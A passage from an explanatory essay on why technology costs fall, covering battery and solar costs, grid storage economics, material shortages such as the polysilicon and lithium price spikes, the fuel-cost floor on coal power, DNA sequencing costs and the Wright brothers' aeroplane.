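Q is the electric charge that the cathode can hold, u is the share of it that the battery can use, V is the voltage, and y is the share of finished cells that pass inspection. The charge Q rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours and the usable share u rose from 84 to 95%, while the voltage V hardly changed. The energy stored in each cell therefore rose from about 5.3 to 10.9 watt-hours. The cost of making one cell fell from roughly $4.20 to $2.30. Together these changes cut the cost per kWh from $810 to $210.

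Storing more energy in a cell of the same size accounted for about 48% of the fall. This cuts costs in the same way as making a solar panel more efficient, because a cell that holds twice the energy still needs only one steel can and one trip along the production line. Better electrode materials hold more lithium per gram, and thinner foils leave room for more of these materials. Cheaper cathode materials contributed another 18%, partly because manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with nickel, manganese and aluminium. Lower factory costs contributed 14%, but the plausible range is 1% to 26% because manufacturers published little about their factories.

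| Share of the fall in cost | Solar modules, 1980–2012 | Solar modules, 2001–2012 | Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 59% | 43% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 47% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 2% |
| Other | 12% | 3% | 14% |

Research accounted for the largest share of the fall in cost for both technologies over the full periods. For batteries, more than 90% of that share came from chemistry and materials science, or about half of the total fall. Battery makers could often put a new cathode material into an existing design without rebuilding the rest of the cell, so laboratory discoveries could reach the factory fairly easily.

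The 2% for learning by doing uses the same narrow definition as the solar figure, so anything engineers learned on a pilot line counts as research. Research and learning by doing are especially hard to separate here because Japanese companies made most of the early cells and kept research and production close together. Research ranked first and scale second in nearly all of the alternative versions of the analysis that Ziegler and colleagues tried.

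Since then, scale may well have overtaken research as a cause of falling costs, as it did for solar after 2001. The typical factory in the model made 120 million cells a year in the early 2010s, or about 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage. Large battery factories now make tens of GWh a year.

### Did batteries defeat the electric car of 1900?

In 1900 American manufacturers built 1,575 electric cars, 1,681 steam cars and 936 petrol cars. Electric cars were quiet and clean, and their drivers didn't have to turn a heavy crank to start them. By the 1920s petrol cars had taken almost the whole market.

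Poor batteries are an obvious possible reason that early electric cars lost out to petrol cars. A lead-acid battery of the time stored perhaps 20 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol holds about 12,000. Even if an early engine turned only a tenth of that energy into motion, a kilogram of petrol did as much work as 60 kilograms of battery. A 400-kilogram battery stored about 8 kWh, enough to drive a light car about 60 kilometres, and took hours to recharge. A petrol car could be refilled in minutes. The best lithium-ion cells now store more than 250 watt-hours per kilogram, so 400 kilograms of them would hold more than 100 kWh.

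But batteries were improving while electric cars lost ground to petrol cars. Thomas Edison brought a tougher nickel-iron battery to market during that decade, and lead-acid batteries got better too. Petrol cars improved faster. Henry Ford launched the Model T in 1908 at $850 and had cut its price below $300 by the mid-1920s, when most electric cars cost several times as much. The electric starter, which Cadillac introduced in its 1912 models, meant drivers no longer had to crank a petrol engine by hand. Avoiding the crank had been one of the best reasons to buy an electric car.

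Electricity was also hard to find outside the cities. Only about a third of American homes had it in 1920, and very few farms did. The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen estimated in 2021 that most American carmakers would probably have chosen electric models if power grids had spread 15 or 20 years sooner. If they are right, the batteries of 1900 were good enough for a large market in and around towns. Delivery companies kept using electric vans on short city routes well after private buyers had given up electric cars.

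The following decades provide a partial test of these explanations. By the 1950s nearly every American home had electricity, yet electric cars did not return. General Motors tried again in 1996 with the EV1, but the first version used lead-acid batteries and still had a short range. Electric cars began to sell in large numbers only in the 2010s, after lithium-ion packs had become much lighter and cheaper. This suggests that the battery was the main constraint for most of the century. The evidence is imperfect because petrol cars had by then gained a century of engineering and a dense network of filling stations, and many governments subsidised electric cars in the 2010s. In the electric car's original defeat, though, the price of the Model T and the lack of an electric grid probably mattered about as much as the battery.

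### Why solar power loses value as its share grows

Solar panels needed batteries less than electric cars did, because other power stations could take over at night. On most grids, the operator calls on the plants with the lowest running costs first, and the most expensive plant still needed sets the price for all of them. Solar plants cost almost nothing to run, but as long as a gas plant is also needed at midday, their owners earn the gas plant's price. Once solar power covers all the demand then, the price falls towards zero and any further output has no buyer.

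In a hypothetical small grid with no storage, demand is always 100 megawatts (MW) and gas power costs $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The sun shines for eight hours a day, and hourly solar output in that time is 25, 50, 75, 100, 100, 75, 50 and 25% of capacity.

| Solar capacity (MW) | Possible output per day (MWh) | Discarded (MWh) | Solar share of electricity | Average earnings per MWh of possible output |
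|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 17% | $60 |
| 120 | 600 | 40 | 23% | $36 |
| 160 | 800 | 160 | 27% | $18 |
| 240 | 1,200 | 480 | 30% | $6 |

Tripling solar capacity from 80 to 240 MW less than doubles solar's share. Owners' earnings per megawatt fall much faster than useful power per megawatt, because at midday owners earn nothing even for the power that customers use. Customers gain what the owners lose on that power, but the discarded output is a loss to everyone.

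Building more solar is worthwhile for the grid as a whole only while it saves more in gas than it costs. Going from 80 to 120 MW adds 200 MWh of possible output a day, of which customers use 160. That saves $9,600 of gas, or $48 for each MWh of new output. New solar power costs about $44 per MWh, so the expansion is just worthwhile. The next 40 MW also adds 200 MWh, but customers can use only 80, so the saving drops to $24 per MWh, well below the cost. So even though solar is cheaper than gas, it is worth building only until it supplies about a quarter of this grid's electricity.

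With 160 MW of solar capacity, a battery could store the 160 MWh that would otherwise go to waste. If it returned 90% of that energy, it would deliver 144 MWh in the evening and raise solar's share from 27% to 33%. The battery is worth building only if storing a MWh costs less than the $60 of gas it replaces.

Real grids have wind, power lines to neighbouring regions and demand that changes by the hour, so prices fall less neatly. The pattern is still easy to see in Chile, which has a lot of solar power. *Chile Battery Storage Now Covers 80% of the Evening Peak* (Mercer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the price in much of the country was below $5 per MWh in 74.7% of early-morning hours, up from 2.8% a year earlier. Previously, prices fell that low mainly at midday. Battery owners earn money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. In Chile the gap between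 those prices is narrowing, so storage, like solar, can lose value as its share grows.

The 80% in Mercer's title probably refers to only part of Chile's demand. Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage unlocks the era of 'anytime solar'* cites figures from the energy think tank Ember that put batteries at just over 10% of the country's evening demand in the first half of 2026. Mercer gives the average battery output at 9 p.m. as almost 1,700 MW, which would cover about 15% of Chile's total evening demand of somewhere above 10,000 MW.

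### How cheap does storage have to be?

In 2019 Micah Ziegler, Yet-Ming Chiang, Jessika Trancik and others estimated how cheap storage would have to be for solar and wind to compete in the US. They used 20 years of solar and wind data from Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts and Texas to calculate the cost of systems that would reliably meet different patterns of demand. IEEE Spectrum's *What energy storage would have to cost for a renewable grid* reported that storage would have to cost $10 to $20 per kWh for solar and wind to match the cost of a nuclear plant that runs all the time. If other sources met demand 5% of the time, storage could cost $150 per kWh.

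The last 5% is expensive because the batteries that cover it would sit idle for most of the year. Suppose a battery costs $125 per kWh of capacity and lasts 20 years. If it is used every day, it delivers about 7,300 kWh for each kWh of capacity, so its purchase price is $17 per MWh delivered, before interest and upkeep. A battery that stores summer solar power for winter delivers only 20 kWh for each kWh of capacity over its life, at $6,250 per MWh. Greentech Media's *Mind the Storage Gap*, using older and higher battery costs, put seasonal storage at tens of thousands of dollars per MWh.

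The installed cost of grid batteries has fallen below $150 per kWh. Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed* (2025) puts a complete grid battery at $125 per kWh in October 2025 in markets outside China and the US, with $75 for equipment from China and $50 for installation and grid connection. Dardour and Zamora (2026) give about $140 per kWh for 2025, about 95% less than in 2010.

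If costs fell by 13% a year, as cell costs did between 1992 and 2016, they would take 13 years to get from $125 to the $20 target. Even free batteries would miss the target if installation still cost $50 per kWh, although a battery that runs for more hours spreads the cost of its grid connection over more kWh. Chiang told IEEE Spectrum that lithium-ion was unlikely to become cheap enough for long-duration storage. He co-founded Form Energy to develop cheaper chemistries.

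The cost per MWh stored is the more useful number for moving power from noon to evening. Ember puts it at $65, so storing half of a plant's output adds about $33 to the $43 average cost of solar electricity, for a total of $76. Balkan Green Energy News' *Solar has become dispatchable anytime at low cost* notes that the $65 excludes the electricity used for charging. In the example grid above, charging is free because the surplus would otherwise be wasted. Even so, stored power at $65 would cost slightly more than gas at $60, though it would be cheaper than gas at $80.

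BloombergNEF puts the cost higher, at $78 per MWh for a four-hour battery project in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power* (2026). That was 27% less than a year earlier, which implies about $107 in 2024. So storage went from clearly too expensive to roughly competitive in about two years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie now finds that in 43 modelled markets, four-hour storage is cheaper than open-cycle gas turbines, the plants that usually cover peaks in demand, according to Kennedy's *Batteries beat gas peakers on cost globally, but U.S. faces trade headwinds* (2026).

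Cheaper equipment explains only part of the fall in storage costs. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds "anytime electricity" from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports that longer lifetimes, higher efficiency and cheaper finance cut Ember's estimate of the cost of storage by 35%, before counting any fall in equipment prices. Lenders charge less when auctions or contracts make a battery's income predictable. The same article reports a ten-year trend in which installed cost fell 20% a year while deployment grew 80% a year. Those figures imply a learning rate of about 23%, close to that of battery cells.

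Round-the-clock solar power needs extra panels as well as batteries. According to Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), supplying a steady 1 kilowatt on an average day in Las Vegas takes 5 kilowatts of panels and a 17 kWh battery. With slightly more panels, the same battery could provide 97% of a constant supply over the year at $104 per MWh, down from $132 a year earlier. Ember put new coal power at $118 and nuclear at $182. The same equipment would reach 99% in Muscat but only 62% in Birmingham, where clouds and short winter days leave the battery empty.

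A later test by Ember and the Global Wind Energy Council used ten years of hourly weather data for every region of the world. Joule Post's *Adding Wind to Solar and Batteries Cuts Firm Power Cost 18%* (2026) gives a median of $105 per MWh for a supply that meets a flat demand 90% of the time from solar and batteries alone. Adding wind lowered this to $86 and cut the batteries needed in Canada by more than half, since wind often blows when the sun is weak. Neither figure includes the cost of supplying the other 10%. Brown's *Solar and batteries can power the world* (2026) includes a fuel-burning backup and still finds that, at costs assumed for 2030, solar and batteries could provide 90% of the electricity for 80% of the world's people at under €80 per MWh.

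Cheap panels can also reduce the need for storage. If a grid has twice as much solar capacity as it can use and discards half the output, each useful MWh costs $88 instead of $44. This is expensive, but much cheaper than storing summer power until winter. IEA PVPS (2026), a research programme of the International Energy Agency, concludes that building extra solar and wind capacity and discarding the surplus can provide power all year at low cost, even without seasonal storage.

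### Did expensive storage delay solar power?

For most of solar's history, free storage would have made little difference on the grid because the panels themselves were too expensive. In a place as sunny as Las Vegas, a panel rated at one watt produces about 44 kWh over 25 years. In 1980 the module alone cost $29.07 per watt to make, or $664 for each MWh it would produce in its lifetime, before interest, installation or profit. That figure fell to about $93 by 2001, still more than the gas power in the example above, and to about $25 by 2012. Until the 2000s, free storage would mainly have helped people who lived far from the grid.

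When panels became cheap, solar grew quickly without waiting for batteries. It supplied 5.6% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2023 and just over 10% in the first half of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). BloombergNEF counted 747 GWh of storage worldwide at the end of 2025, excluding pumped hydro, according to Colthorpe's *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (2026). The world's solar plants produce about 8,500 GWh on an average day, so this storage could hold less than a tenth of a day's output. While solar's share of supply was low, it could rely on existing gas and hydro plants, which could reduce their output at noon. An electric car had no such substitute for its battery, which helps to explain why electric cars had to wait for lithium-ion.

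The lack of cheap storage starts to limit solar power as its share of electricity rises. Energy Connects' *Cheaper Battery Storage Enabling ‘Anytime’ Solar, Ember Says* describes grids that had to turn away solar and wind power in 2025 to stay stable. In China, forecasters expect fewer new solar plants in 2026, partly because midday electricity prices have collapsed. Global averages hide this problem, because a region with 30% solar power can be discarding output while its neighbour has hardly any solar.

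Storage is now growing much faster than solar. BloombergNEF counted 307 GWh of new storage in 2025 and expects 535 GWh in 2026, more than two-thirds of all the storage installed before then. Ember's count for 2025 was lower, about 250 GWh, which Argus Media reports was enough to shift 14% of that year's new solar output to other hours. Ember expects that share to rise to 34% in 2026. Part of the increase comes from slower growth in solar.

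Battery storage is growing in more countries. Australia added nearly 8,000 MW of batteries in 2025, almost nine times as much as in 2024, according to IEA's *Battery storage is scaling up and taking on a larger system role*. Energy-Storage.News reports that batteries met 24% of evening demand in Bulgaria in the first half of 2026. Three years earlier, solar had met almost none of it. If a lack of storage limited solar's share, such countries should be able to keep adding panels after others have to slow down. Three years of data are too few to tell, and Bulgaria is a small country that can also send surplus power to its neighbours.

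## How do material shortages interrupt or end a fall in cost?

When a technology grows quickly, demand for a raw material can exceed supply and make the technology more expensive for a while. This happened to solar panels in the mid-2000s and to batteries in 2022 and 2026. Coal power had a more lasting problem, because a large part of its cost was fuel, and the price of coal did not fall over the long term.

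If a material makes up a share s of a product's cost and its price rises by a fraction g, the product's cost immediately rises by a fraction s·g, provided the manufacturer uses the same amount and nothing else changes. When silicon is 14% of the cost of a solar panel, a doubling of its price raises the panel's cost by 14%.

### The polysilicon shortage of 2004 to 2008

Solar cells and computer chips are both made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon. Until 1998 solar manufacturers relied entirely on scrap from the chip industry, according to Bernreuter Research's *What is driving the roller-coaster ride of the polysilicon price?* (2025). Then the chip market slumped, and polysilicon makers that had just expanded to supply it sold their surplus to solar companies. In 2003 a kilogram of polysilicon cost about $28 on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery. MIT Technology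 Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008) gives $24, perhaps because that figure includes some cheaper scrap.

In January 2004 Germany raised its guaranteed price for solar electricity, and German installations more than quadrupled within the year. The chip industry was also growing fast.

| Year | Average spot price of polysilicon, per kg | Growth in world solar installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $45 | 90% |
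| 2005 | $115 | 35% |
| 2006 | $250 | 19% |
| 2007 | $330 | 62% |
| 2008 | $360 | 116% |
| 2009 | $80 | 25% |

These are Bernreuter Research's estimates. MIT Technology Review puts the 2007 price higher, at $400, and the peak came in March 2008 at $475.

Polysilicon makers needed 18 to 24 months to expand a plant and up to three years to build a new one. They also started late. A study for the European Commission had predicted in 1999 that solar companies would run short of silicon towards 2005, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*. But the polysilicon makers had lost money on their last expansion and would not build again without long contracts and large advance payments. Solar companies could still buy cheaply on the spot market, so they saw no reason to sign. They began signing in 2005, after the price had roughly tripled.

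During the shortage, solar companies also found ways to use less new silicon. Thinner wafers cut silicon use from 13 to 10 grams per watt in 2005. In 2007, solar companies bought 60% more scrap from chipmakers, and output of thin-film panels, which contain no crystalline silicon, more than doubled. So the shortage slowed the growth of solar power in 2005 and 2006 but did not stop it.

The high price also attracted far too many new producers, and the number of polysilicon plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010. Many opened just as the financial crisis made solar projects harder to fund and Spain capped its subsidies. By the second half of 2009 polysilicon cost $55 to $60, and more than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013. Polysilicon had swung between shortage and glut since at least 1981, as happens in other industries with expensive factories that take years to build, such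 as memory chips.

### What the shortage did to panel prices

The cost model of Kavlak and colleagues gives a sense of how much a silicon shortage could raise the cost of a solar panel. In 2001 the silicon in a panel cost $0.56 per watt at $36 a kilogram, so each watt took about 15.6 grams. A rise to $250 a kilogram would have added $214 × 0.0156, or about $3.30 per watt, to a panel that cost $4.08 per watt to make, an increase of 82%.

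By 2012 panels used only about 5.4 grams of silicon per watt, so the same rise of $214 per kilogram would have added about $1.15 per watt. Panel makers had become much less exposed to the price of silicon in dollars, but the increase would still have more than doubled the cost of a panel, which was $1.08 per watt. Their exposure in percentage terms had not fallen much because everything else in the panel had become cheaper about as fast as the silicon had.

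Real panel prices rose much less than this, from an average of $3.10 per watt in 2003 to $3.35 in 2004. Most panel makers bought silicon under contract at well below the spot price. Silicon accounted for at most a third of a panel's cost, according to MIT Technology Review. If a panel cost around $3.50 per watt, a third is less than $1.20. At 10 grams of silicon per watt, that implies an average price of less than $120 a kilogram, when the spot price was $250 or more.

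The polysilicon shortage ended more than two decades of steady decline in panel prices. In *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules*, Reichelstein and Sahoo (2015) compared prices with the long-run trend of a 20% fall per doubling of cumulative production. Prices in 2008 and 2009 were clearly above that trend, which most people in the industry attributed to polysilicon. They then used the accounts of ten large manufacturers to estimate a break-even price that included the cost of factories and tax. Actual prices were close to this estimate between 2008 and 2010, so panel makers were not making unusual profits from the shortage. Much of the extra money probably went to their silicon suppliers.

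Prices then fell below the trend line. They dropped 40% in 2011, and at the end of 2012 panels sold for about $0.80 per watt, while manufacturers needed $1.19 to break even. Reichelstein and Sahoo attribute most of that gap to excess factory capacity. Underlying costs had kept falling throughout, faster than the long-run trend. A forecaster who looked only at prices would have concluded, largely wrongly, that progress stalled in 2006 and accelerated sharply in 2012.

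The silicon shortage is barely visible in the data over a longer period, because silicon cost less in 2012 than in 2001. The shortage may have helped lower costs a little in the long run, because it gave manufacturers a strong reason to learn to cut thinner wafers, and they kept doing so after silicon became cheap again.

### Why battery prices rose in 2022 and 2026

BloombergNEF has recorded only two yearly increases in the price of battery packs since 2010. One was in 2022, when the average rose by about 7%, to $151 per kWh. Much lithium is sold as lithium carbonate, which reached almost 600,000 yuan a tonne in China late that year. A battery needs very roughly 0.6 kilograms of it per kWh, so at the peak price the lithium alone would have cost about $50 per kWh. McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, also blames the industry's heavy reliance at the time on cathodes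 made with nickel and cobalt, which meant that a spike in metal prices was passed directly to buyers.

Lithium producers expanded, and the average pack price fell to $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). It fell again in 2025, to $108, although lithium had become somewhat more expensive and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had driven up the price of cobalt by restricting exports. Manufacturers were using more iron-phosphate cells, which contain no cobalt, and had protected themselves with long contracts and hedges. McKerracher warned that metal prices would eventually raise battery prices if they stayed high. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reported that BloombergNEF nevertheless forecast a further 3% fall for 2026.

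Instead the price rose 5%, to $117. The comparison is with $111 rather than $108, because BloombergNEF restates earlier years for inflation, as figures in EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) show. Kothari gives the breakdown:

| Market | Average pack price in 2026, per kWh | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
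| Electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| China | $88 | +2% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |

Lithium explains part of the rise. Its price had tripled by March, according to *BESS prices set to increase in short-term* (2026), an Energy-Storage.news article on battery energy storage systems (BESS) that also mentions supply disruption from the war between the US and Iran. According to 陆 (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, the price rose from about 80,000 yuan a tonne in early December to a recent high of about 210,000. At 0.6 kilograms per kWh, that increase adds about $11 per kWh. The average price of a storage pack rose by about $17 per kWh, so lithium could account for a good part of the rise but not all of it, especially since its price was near its high for only part of the year.

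Car batteries also need lithium, but their price hardly changed, which suggests that the difference came from demand. Buyers wanted more storage than BloombergNEF had expected, especially in China, and some iron-phosphate cells ran short. Storage packs had also been unusually cheap in 2025, when their price fell 45% in one year and Chinese factories made more than twice as many storage cells as the world installed. According to *Rising lithium battery material prices trigger widespread inflation* (Huang, 2026), many in the industry took this overcapacity for granted until material prices had been rising for a year. Even after the 23% price rise for storage packs, they cost about a third less than in 2024.

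Battery prices rose 16% in North America but fell 4% in Europe, where buyers still had access to cheap Chinese batteries. Metal prices can't easily explain the difference, because metals sell on a world market. Kothari attributes the North American increase to US tariffs and a shift to local production. The US had raised one of its tariffs on Chinese batteries to 25%, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US battery imports fall to five-year low* reports that imports from China were at their lowest since 2021.

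China's tax changes had a smaller effect. In April 2026 the government cut the tax rebate on exported batteries from 9% to 6%, and in September it introduced a 2% consumption tax. If manufacturers passed on the full amount, the rebate cut would raise average export prices for 2026 by a little over 2%, and the consumption tax would raise the average price of the batteries it covers by less than 1%. The effect will be larger in 2027, because the rebate ends in January and the consumption tax doubles in September.

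BloombergNEF still expects the average to fall in 2027. Its head of battery supply chain research, Evelina Stoikou, told Kothari that prices had peaked early in 2026 and had fallen since. She thinks swings in supply, demand and policy rarely change the direction of prices over five or ten years. *Lithium carbonate prices fall 10.3%, energy storage cells extend decline* (Das, 2026) cites a forecast of a slight lithium surplus by 2027, which would make this shortage shorter than the one in polysilicon.

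### Coal power and the price of fuel

A plant that burns coal has to keep buying its most important material for as long as it runs. James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and Jessika Trancik, in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, calculated the cost of US coal power from 1882 to 2006 with an equation that adds up three parts:

cost per kWh = M + (P + T)/(ρ·η) + (S·R)/(8,760·F)

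M is the cost of operation and maintenance. The second term is the cost of fuel, which is the sum of the coal price P and the transport cost T, divided by the coal's energy content ρ and the plant's efficiency η. The third term is the cost of construction, where S is the cost of building each kilowatt of capacity, R is the share of that cost the owner must repay each year with interest, F is the plant's average output as a fraction of its maximum, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

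For about 80 years, coal power became cheaper in much the same way as other technologies. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. By the 1960s the average plant turned about 33% into electricity, so generating a kWh took less than a tenth as much coal. Plants also became cheaper to build between 1902 and 1970.

American coal plants then stopped becoming more efficient and cheaper to build. Physics limits the steam cycle in current designs to an efficiency of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and generator reduce that to about 32%. Raising the 46% limit requires hotter, higher-pressure steam and more expensive materials. American utilities evidently decided it wasn't worth the money, although efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan. Construction costs rose from 1970 to 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. The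 price of coal also jumped in 1974, but fuel was not the only reason coal power stopped getting cheaper.

Because coal plants' efficiency has stayed flat, their fuel cost per kWh follows the price of coal, which has no long-term trend. McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if construction costs started falling again, the total cost of the plants' electricity would fall only until fuel made up most of it. They call this limit a fluctuating floor because it moves with the price of coal.

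They expect coal prices to continue without a trend because coal is a traded commodity. If traders could predict a steady fall in its price, they could make easy profits, and their trading would remove the pattern. This argument seems too strong by itself, because polysilicon is also a traded commodity, and its spot price fell from $28 a kilogram in 2003 to less than $7 in December 2025, even before adjusting for inflation, as the factories that make it improved. The long record of coal prices is better evidence for the floor than the argument about trading.

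A floor on a product's cost can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $10 pays for a material whose price never changes, while the other $90 falls by 13% a year.

| Year | Total cost | Material's share of the cost | Fall in total cost over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 10% | 11.7% |
| 10 | $32 | 31% | 9.0% |
| 20 | $16 | 64% | 4.6% |
| 30 | $11 | 88% | 1.6% |

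In the first ten years, the yearly fall in cost hardly slows, and a forecaster could easily mistake the slowdown for noise. The material becomes important only because the other costs have fallen so far.

### Did batteries reach a floor?

In 2019 I-Yun Lisa Hsieh and colleagues at MIT argued in *Learning only buys you so much* that material costs would set a floor under battery prices. A simple experience curve, extended far enough, puts the price of a battery below the price of the metals inside it. Their model avoided this by treating the cost of minerals as a floor under the price of the finished cathode material, and the cost of materials as a floor under the price of the pack. Only the part of each price above its floor could fall with experience. For packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt in the cathode, they forecast a price of about $124 per kWh in 2030, which they considered too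 high for electric cars to compete fully with petrol cars.

The average pack already cost just $108 in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2018, when Hsieh and colleagues were writing, and 2025, so this is about $85 in 2018 dollars. But the average includes iron-phosphate packs, which their forecast did not cover. The IEA reports that iron-phosphate batteries were more than 40% cheaper than nickel-based ones in 2025. If iron-phosphate batteries made up half of car batteries and the average car pack cost about $100, a nickel-based pack cost around $125, or a little under $100 in 2018 dollars. By this rough estimate, the forecast was already about a quarter too high for nickel-based batteries five years before its target date, and it was much further off for batteries in general.

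Hsieh and colleagues had recommended research into other chemistries, and switching chemistry did lower the minimum cost of materials. Iron and phosphate are cheap, and manufacturers who switched to them no longer had to pay for nickel and cobalt. The minimum still depends on the price of lithium. The lithium in a kWh of storage costs about $7 at early December 2026 prices, compared with $18 at the year's high and $50 at the 2022 peak. Graphite, copper and other materials add to that. Some packs sold for as little as $50 per kWh in 2025, which suggests that the average storage pack price of $89 per kWh can still fall. Factories are now starting to produce sodium-ion batteries, which contain no lithium and could lower the minimum again.

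### Telling a delay from a floor

A material shortage raises a product's cost more when the material makes up a large share of that cost, but a large share doesn't make the shortage permanent. Silicon reached as much as a third of the cost of a solar panel in the 2000s, and within a few years panels were cheaper than ever. Solar companies could use less silicon per watt, and new plants could make more silicon from quartz, which is abundant. Once coal plants stopped becoming more efficient, however, they could not use much less coal per kWh, and the price of coal showed no sign of a lasting fall. This limited how cheap coal power could get, but buyers could switch to gas or solar power, so the price of electricity could fall below that limit.

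A high price doesn't always bring new supply quickly. Kavlak (2018), in *Drivers of photovoltaics cost evolution*, collected 40 years of production data for 32 metals and found that output typically grew by 2.3% a year, and never by more than 15%. She compared these rates with the growth needed to supply a much larger solar industry by 2030. Silicon panels could provide all the world's electricity without silicon output growing faster than the output of other metals had in the past. Some thin-film panels would need unprecedented growth in metal production even in cautious scenarios, because they use metals such as tellurium and indium, which miners obtain as by-products of copper and zinc. A copper mine earns most of its money from copper, so a higher tellurium price gives it little reason to mine more. Thin-film panels helped the industry through the silicon shortage of 2007, but those that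 use these by-product metals could not have replaced silicon on a large scale.

Past growth rates are only a rough guide to how fast supply can expand. World lithium output roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, growing by more than 30% a year. That was enough to end the shortage of 2022, but growth over four years can easily exceed what an industry sustains for decades.

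## In which technologies did the rate of improvement itself jump?

Solar panels and batteries became common mainly because fairly steady improvement took them past one price threshold after another. A jump in the rate of improvement, by contrast, appears as a bend in a logarithmic plot. DNA sequencing has the best-documented bend. The evidence is more mixed for powered flight and cheap space launch, which people often describe as similar breakthroughs.

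### DNA sequencing

Sequencing DNA means reading the order of its chemical letters, called bases. A megabase is a million bases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began tracking its sequencing centres' costs in 2001, and *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full record. The last two columns are calculated from the centres' costs and cumulative output.

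| Period | Cost per megabase | Fall per year | Fall per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $5,292 to $397 | 35% | 40% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $397 to $0.09 | 88% | 58% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $0.09 to $0.006 | 23% | 40% |

Until 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, which sorts DNA fragments by length in thin tubes. The machines that replaced it fix millions of fragments to a surface and photograph them all while enzymes copy them. Processing so many fragments at once made each one very cheap to read.

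Sequencing costs fell faster both per year and per doubling of output, so more frequent doublings can't explain all of the speedup. The figures per doubling are rough because they leave out sequencing done before 2001 or at other laboratories.

The curve slightly exaggerates how suddenly costs fell, because NHGRI left the new machines out of its figures until January 2008, although the first had gone on sale in 2005. But costs kept falling after it added them, by 77% a year between April 2008 and October 2011, so the new method did improve much faster than the old one.

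The cost of a whole human genome fell less than the cost of a megabase, from $7.1 million in October 2007 to $7,743 four years later. The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, compared with 500 to 600 before, so NHGRI assumed that a useful genome required reading each base 30 times on average instead of six. Short fragments are also hard to put in order without an existing genome to compare them with. The cheap genomes of 2011 therefore depended on the one the Human Genome Project had already produced, at a cost of about $450 million for the sequence itself.

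The fast progress lasted about four years. Costs then fell slowly, except for a drop of about 70% between April and July 2015, when the centres began using a system that ran many machines in parallel with largely unchanged chemistry. Sequencing a genome cost $562 in May 2022, when the record ends.

Ultima Genomics (2026), an American maker of sequencing machines, advertises a $60 genome. This isn't comparable with NHGRI's $562, which includes labour, equipment and overheads. University of Michigan's *Advanced Genomics Core Among First to Launch Ultima Genomics UG 100* describes the company's earlier $100 genome as the cost of raw reagents, the chemicals used up in a run. It is fairer to compare the $60 with Ultima's own earlier prices. According to The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*, the company started at $100 and reached $80 a year later.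 The fall to $60 since its launch in early 2024 works out at about 17% a year, much closer to the pace since 2011 than to the pace in 2008.

### Powered flight

An aeroplane in level flight needs an engine power of

P = m·g·v / (η · L/D)

Here m is the aeroplane's mass, v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, η is the propeller's efficiency, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, which depends largely on the wings. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a mass of about 340 kilograms with its pilot and flew at about 13 metres per second. With rough values of 0.75 for η and 7 for L/D, it needed about 8.3 kilowatts, or 11 horsepower. Its engine weighed about 82 kilograms, so the Flyer could not have flown with an engine that weighed much more than 7 kilograms per horsepower.

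| Engine | Year | Horsepower | Kilograms per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Daimler petrol engine | 1885 | 0.5 | about 100 |
| Mercedes car engine | 1901 | 35 | 6.6 |
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 12 | 6.8 |
| Langley's Aerodrome | 1903 | 52 | 1.8 |
| Gnome rotary | 1909 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Liberty | 1917 | 400 | 1.0 |

A petrol-powered aeroplane was not feasible in 1885 but was by about 1901, largely because carmakers had wanted lighter engines. Weight per horsepower fell by roughly 16% a year between the Daimler and Mercedes engines, and by 11% a year from the Mercedes to the Liberty. These few engines differ too much to give exact rates, but they show no sudden acceleration around 1903.

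Powered flight took more than a good engine. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine with almost four times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights'. His Aerodrome fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. It had a weak frame and poor controls, and its pilot had no gliding experience.

The Wrights had worked on control first. They twisted the wings to make the aircraft roll, used an elevator at the front to raise or lower the nose, and added a movable rudder after finding that a glider could swing the wrong way in a turn. They made hundreds of practice glides in 1902. When their early gliders produced less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes, which led them to longer, narrower wings that raise L/D. They also designed each propeller as a rotating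 wing, which raised η. Doubling either L/D or η halves the power an aeroplane needs, so better aerodynamics could substitute for a better engine.

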